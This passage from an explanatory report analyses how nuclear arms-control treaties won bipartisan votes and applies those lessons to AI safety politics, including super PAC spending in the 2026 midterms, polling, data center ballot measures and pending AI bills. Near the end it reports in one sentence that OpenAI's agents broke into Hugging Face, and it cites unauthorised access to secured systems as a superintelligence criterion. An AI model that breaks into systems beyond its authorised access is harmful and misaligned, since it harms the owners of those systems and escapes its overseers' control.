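New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes if every senator took part. When he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex. Officials contacted the main Republican negotiator, Kyl, at least thirty times. He had helped defeat the test ban. Republicans made large gains in that November's elections, and Obama added about $4 billion, raising the total to roughly $85 billion. He also assured senators that the treaty would not limit missile defense.

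Kyl withdrew his support that month and later voted no. The administration kept its offer open and turned to Bob Corker of Tennessee, another Republican well to the right of the pivotal senator. It also recruited Republican former officials such as James Baker and Brent Scowcroft. Thirteen Republicans voted yes on December 22. If Obama had waited two weeks for the new Senate, he would have needed 14 Republican votes instead of nine.

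Only part of the $85 billion was a concession, because Obama accepted that the weapons complex needed some modernization and would have spent some of the money anyway. He did say the spending went beyond what he would have preferred. Some disarmament supporters thought he had conceded too much.

The Republicans who helped him also took a risk. Lugar was the treaty's leading Republican supporter, and conservative critics held his vote for it, among others, against him in the 2012 primary, which he lost.

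### Four former officials

In a January 2007 Wall Street Journal op-ed, Shultz, Kissinger, Nunn and William Perry called for a world free of nuclear weapons. Shultz and Kissinger had served Republican presidents as secretary of state, Perry had been Clinton's defense secretary, and Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. They presented the goal as a continuation of Reagan's hopes and proposed practical steps toward it, including ratifying the test ban.

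None of them could plausibly be called a pacifist, which made the appeal hard to dismiss. Both parties' presidential candidates in 2008, Obama and John McCain, endorsed the goal, and for a short time disarmament was not clearly associated with either party.

Then Obama became president and adopted the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons in a speech in Prague in April 2009. During the New START debate, Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that someone who believed in "zero nuclear weapons" could not be an effective negotiator. Two of the most famous Republicans in foreign policy had endorsed the same goal less than four years earlier, but they probably could not protect it from suspicion once a Democratic president was its best-known supporter.

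The appeal had more influence on a limited treaty. In December 2010, Kissinger and Shultz joined three other Republican former secretaries of state in urging the Senate to approve New START. But the Senate has not voted on the test ban again. Retired officials can make it respectable for their party's members to support a policy, but unlike Kyl or Corker, they cannot vote in the Senate or bargain on behalf of senators.

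### Iran, and how long agreements last

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Obama did not submit the agreement as a treaty because he had no chance of winning the required two-thirds vote in a Republican-controlled Senate. Forty-seven Republican senators had already warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". In September, all 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted to move ahead with a resolution against the agreement, two votes short of the 60 they needed. The filibuster blocked the resolution, but no Republican senator had supported the agreement, and Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018.

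| Agreement | Vote in the Senate | Period of US participation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 88–2 | 1972–2002 | George W. Bush withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 93–5 | 1988–2019 | Trump withdrew, citing Russian violations |
| New START | 71–26 | 2011–2026 | It expired |
| Iran agreement | No vote to approve it | 2015–2018 | Trump withdrew |

The treaties lasted much longer, but the ratification votes may not be the main reason. Presidents tend to seek ratification for agreements that both parties already find acceptable, and those would probably last longer even without a vote.

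A large majority also protects a treaty less than it protects an ordinary law, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Trump left both the INF Treaty, which 93 senators had approved, and the Iran agreement, which no Republican had supported.

New START had a different weakness. Its terms allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to in 2021 without another Senate vote. Support from both American parties did not prevent Russia from suspending its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement. The weapons programs that Obama conceded to help win Republican votes continue, even though the treaty's limits have ended.

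An agreement's effects before it ends also matter. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, and Trump's later withdrawal could not undo that. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 agreement, but it kept the knowledge and equipment to make more and began exceeding the agreement's limits a year after Trump withdrew.

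### Choosing a sponsor for AI policy

Kreps and colleagues' argument suggests that an AI safety group looking for Republican sponsors may be wrong to start with the obvious candidates, those who already distrust AI companies, such as Josh Hawley. Other Republicans expect Hawley to favor restrictions, so his support tells them little about whether a particular restriction is wise. A senator known for wanting to beat China in AI would be more persuasive, especially one with technical knowledge or a seat on the Armed Services Committee. In the House, Jay Obernolte comes closer to this description. He has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence and supports preemption of state laws.

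The argument applies most directly to a treaty with China. In the new Senate, Democrats would need 11 Republican votes to ratify one, the same number they would need to override a veto. A Republican president could probably win those votes more easily than a Democrat could, so advocates have a reason not to give up on Republican presidential candidates. But the president also has to want a treaty, and a Democrat who wants one may be more useful to advocates than a Republican who could get it ratified but never tries.

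The concessions needed to win support could also be more harmful for AI than for nuclear weapons. Carter and Obama sought support for their treaties by backing military programs that the treaties didn't cover. Republicans might support safety tests for commercial models in return for faster development of military AI, or for preemption of state laws. Either concession could increase the risks that the tests are meant to reduce.

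AI also attracts many more interest groups than arms control does. Kreps and colleagues caution that few groups work on arms control, which makes it easier for a president to settle matters with one or two senators. Shortly before the New START vote, a Pew survey found that 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. AI companies, unions and child-safety groups follow AI bills closely, and each may demand its own concession. Few members of Congress have the authority on AI that Nunn had on defense.

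Advocates might try to win a skeptical senator's support with fewer concessions by involving the senator from the start, but SALT II shows that this can fail. To win over Henry Jackson, by then a leading critic of arms control, Carter's administration let Jackson's protégé Edward Rowny represent the military in the negotiations. Rowny resigned just before the treaty was signed, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

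## AI safety groups in the 2026 US elections

In the 2026 elections, AI safety groups outspent the network that wanted lighter AI regulation, and many of the candidates the safety groups backed won. But Democrats did so well that year that many of those candidates would probably have won without help.

### What the two networks spent

Public First, which has one arm for each party, says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future, its industry-funded opponent, spent at least $54 million and backed 48 candidates, 41 of whom had won when two of its races were still undecided.

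These totals are far larger than the sums the networks reported spending for or against candidates. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists only $23.3 million for that network by October, in 14 races. Trackers like this one use reports to the Federal Election Commission, which generally leave out a nonprofit's advertisements about a bill. Public First's own figure probably includes these advertisements and money it passed to other committees. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that one of those committees, which supported Scott Wiener in California, received $3 million.

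| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Reported spending in primaries | About $23 million | About $27 million |
| Spending in the general election | Little directly on candidates | About $10 million |
| In support of Democrats | $15.6 million | $7.2 million |
| In support of Republicans | $6.5 million | $9.3 million |
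| Against Democrats | None | $8.0 million |
| Against Republicans | $0.8 million | None |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The party figures run to October for Public First but only to July for Leading the Future. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million from both networks in the primaries. Subtracting Leading the Future's $27.4 million gives Public First's figure for the primaries, $23.3 million, which is everything it had reported by October.

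Other counts differ because they include different committees. Gage gives $44.4 million for all the super PACs that favor regulation and $27.9 million for those on the industry's side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Committees had until December 3 to file their post-election reports, so these numbers may still rise.

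Anthropic's gifts to Public First's nonprofit parent had reached $40 million by the election. The company barred the use of its money on elections, but its employees could spend their own. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that they gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that the network's lead super PAC had raised by the end of September. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million of it.

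Both networks mostly avoided close races in the fall. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. More than a year before the midterms, and in the same week as Wiener, he announced a run for Congress (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*). He ran for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up, which is so heavily Democratic that the primary would in effect decide the election. Leading the Future made him its top target and spent $8.1 million against him. Public First spent even more to support him. He finished second in the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator.

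Press accounts agree on what Leading the Future spent but give several figures for Bores's side:

- Citation Needed lists $13.2 million from Public First's Democratic arm. Adding the $8.1 million spent against him gives $21.3 million, which is Sledge's total for the race.
- *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) has a lower total of $18.9 million for both sides, but its data stop the day before the primary.
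- NDTV Profit and Stan put Public First's spending at about $15 million, perhaps because they include money that does not appear in the candidate filings.
- ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew summary of a Politico investigation, gives $19 million for all the groups that favored regulation. This presumably includes allies such as Dream NYC, which Gage says is funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

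By any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future and still lost.

The industry made little policy gain from Bores's defeat. Lasher, who won the seat, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out. Leading the Future, which disliked the act, had spent $8.1 million. The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved.

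Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other legislators than about who won the seat. But legislators could also see that Public First would spend heavily to defend someone the industry attacked. Leading the Future also lost donors over the race. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, canceled a planned $25 million donation after employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

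Public First also spent heavily, putting 56% of its reported candidate spending into a contest between two supporters of the same safety law. The best defense of that decision is that abandoning Bores might have convinced other state legislators that writing an AI law could end their careers. Nobody knows yet whether the spending reassured them.

### Winners and losers at Public First

Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. According to Crowell & Moring, he plans to propose federal safety requirements with independent verification, fines for violations, and whistleblower protections. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won a swing district after making his AI record central to his campaign. Wiener's district would have elected a Democrat anyway, so Public First could at most have affected which one, while Rutinel's could have gone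 to either party.

Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her primary against the progressive Nida Allam. Public First supported Foushee with $1.6 million. Other winning Democrats it supported included Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Brian Poindexter in Ohio.

Most of the Republicans it backed in competitive districts lost. Gage lists Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida among the losing candidates, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the exception. Her list leaves out two Republicans in heavily Republican states. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, received about $1 million in support, and Kevin Hern, who ran for the Senate in Oklahoma, received about $800,000.

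Singer's race shows that neither network followed party lines. The safety network, Public First, spent about $860,000 supporting Singer, a Republican, and another $740,000 against a Republican rival. The industry's network, Leading the Future, spent more than $300,000 in the primaries supporting the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November.

### Choosing opponents to defeat

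Two newer groups mainly tried to defeat candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance began in June with money from AI company employees and from teachers' and professors' unions. Its stated goal is "to make AI money politically toxic". Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage classes both as AI populists, who think the main problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, and want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry.

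Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates in the general election and Tomorrow Together opposed six, all of whom lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten targets in total, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the Democrats' good year, in which the party flipped more than 40 House seats.

A national swing toward Democrats can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. But this is only one race, and local voters may have had other reasons to replace him.

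### Why win rates do not measure influence

A group can get a high win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats, and it lost all three competitive general elections it entered.

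A group's win rate can be a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance, and its money changes nothing. It will still win an average of 41.2 of its 48 races (39.2 + 2). A second group backs 17 candidates with even chances and raises each one's chance to 60%. It will win an average of 10.2 races, compared with 8.5 without its help. The first group has a much higher win rate, about 86% compared with 60%, although only the second had any influence.

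The actual networks had records close to these, but that doesn't show that Public First changed any results. Measuring its effect would require comparing its candidates with similar ones who got no help. Seventeen candidates are too few for a precise answer, and Public First presumably chose people it expected to do well.

South Carolina shows how little money can do against a national trend. Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, in a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

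Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee influence over them in office. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Public First could have the same problem with the winners it backed, especially those elected mainly for other reasons.

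### What voters said about AI

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger over data centers helped Democrats win.

The 56% figure is easy to overread. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that voters could call several issues major factors, and that even more of them named government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Hiscott and Hendrycks call AI's effect on congressional races unclear, even though their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit if AI had decided the election. The question also combined AI with data centers, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about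 human extinction would have given the same answer.

AI looks much less important when pollsters ask people to choose between issues. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked the subject 10th out of 11. Cato opposes most regulation, but other organizations conducted these polls. The results are compatible with the exit poll, because AI could reinforce many people's dislike of a candidate without being the main reason for their vote.

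*Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (The Blaze, 2026) cites Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as finding that Democrats running for governor did better if they didn't support banning data centers. That comparison is weak, since candidates in different states faced different voters and opponents.

### Data centers on the ballot

By Gage's count, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota. NDTV Profit gives a higher count of 43 cities that voted for restrictions, perhaps because more results had come in.

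Some of the measures would ban data centers or suspend their construction in a city or county, while others only require approval for a project or change zoning rules. Cato notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. People are also more likely to put such a measure on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the result of 40 out of 41 does not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

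The results are better evidence of opposition to a local nuisance than of support for AI safety. A company can build in another county, or abroad, and train the same model there, and none of the restrictions would require it to test the model for dangerous abilities. But the campaigns have given many people a reason to distrust AI companies and some experience in defeating them, and safety advocates may be able to draw on both.

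### Money for both parties, seats for one

By October, 67% of Public First's reported spending had gone to supporting Democrats and 28% to supporting Republicans. The Democratic share was larger because the network spent $13.2 million supporting Bores in a Manhattan primary. In all other races, it spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats.

The results were much more one-sided. Public First gained several Democratic allies in the House, while most of the Republicans it backed in close races lost. This doesn't show that supporting AI regulation hurt those Republicans, because most of the Republicans the industry backed in the closest races also lost. NBC projected that Democrats had won their largest House total since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). A group that backs both parties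 can expect to lose its more vulnerable allies in whichever party has a bad year.

Supporting both parties has a weakness when a movement needs votes from both at once. In a Democratic year, the Republicans most likely to lose their seats are those in competitive districts, who often have the most reason to cooperate. Those who remain mostly come from safe districts, where the Republican primary matters more than the general election. If Public First wants Republican votes in 2027 and 2028, it may do better to help a few Republicans like Maloy in safe districts than to help Republicans beat Democrats in competitive ones.

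### A Democratic campaign theme

No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024. In the 2026 campaign, 659 did, according to ynet, and another 387 attacked the big technology companies directly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown used voters' unease about data centers to return to the Senate from Ohio, and that Gina Hinojosa did the same to win the governorship of Texas. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology executives of building bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction". This is a rare case of a prominent Democrat combining resentment of the rich with the safety movement's central concern.

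McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, summed up the result as "the techlash is blue". In the states whose exit polls Cato examined, voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were more likely to favor the Democrat. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, or people who already planned to vote for them may have picked up the party's theme. But concern about AI was not limited to Democratic strongholds. In Texas, 57% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, as did 53% in Mississippi, and majorities in both states thought AI would hurt society.

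The election probably made AI more of a Democratic issue. Safety groups had little to do with this, since most of the pressure came from Democratic candidates, local anger about data centers, and Trump's friendships with technology executives. Even if Public First had been strictly nonpartisan, it could not have stopped those 659 advertisements.

Republicans have responded in different ways. In September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned of existential risk, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" like his impeachments, treating the danger as another partisan attack on him. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost to Hinojosa, had courted data centers but then ordered a pause. After the election, Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed his party for siding with the technology companies, and the Republican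 lobbyist Greta Joynes said the slogan "beat China" had failed to persuade voters. Politicians who think they lost an election over an issue may adopt the winning side's position, but it is not yet clear how many Republicans in the next Congress will.

### Congress in December 2026

The first four proposals in this table have sponsors from both parties, while the last two come only from Democrats and Bernie Sanders:

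| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan | John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make companies able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it in some catastrophes |
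| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a regulator is ready |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna (D) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist |

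The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Trahan–Obernolte draft, has 11 more sponsors from both parties. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act on AI before the election. Democrats can schedule such votes themselves from January, but they will still need Trump's signature and the votes of four Republican senators to end debate.

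Thune, the majority leader in the outgoing Senate, may be more useful than Hawley in finding those four. He isn't known for attacking technology companies, so his support would be better evidence that a testing rule was reasonable, as hawks' support was for nuclear treaties. He could probably also get more in return, such as weaker penalties or limits on state laws.

The Sanders ban has no realistic chance of becoming law before 2029. It lacks the Republican votes it needs, Trump would veto it, and many Democrats prefer milder measures. Its definition of superintelligence is another obstacle. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. AI already does some of both. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the research group METR estimated in November that AI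 was responsible for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Depending on how the bill combines its criteria, companies could argue that it covers models they already have.

A vote on data centers gives a better idea of what can pass. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill by Republican Shelley Moore Capito and others. The bill would change federal permitting rules, which builders want, and protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centers, which voters want. Senators could still amend or reject it, but this combination drew far more than 60 votes. An AI safety bill could similarly combine a testing rule for the largest developers with a single national reporting form to save them paperwork.

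Democrats will also have to agree among themselves. A party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan." They describe one group that wants to start with rules most people accept, such as a federal version of the disclosure duties in California and New York, and another that has taken up the safety groups' demand for independent audits. Progressives want moratoriums and protection for workers.

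Disclosure is the most likely of these to win four Republican votes and Trump's signature, although he has so far accepted only voluntary measures. It would also change the least, because state law already requires the largest companies to disclose much of the same information. Independent audits would reduce the risk more, but Republicans who share Trump's dislike of mandatory rules would have more reason to vote against them.
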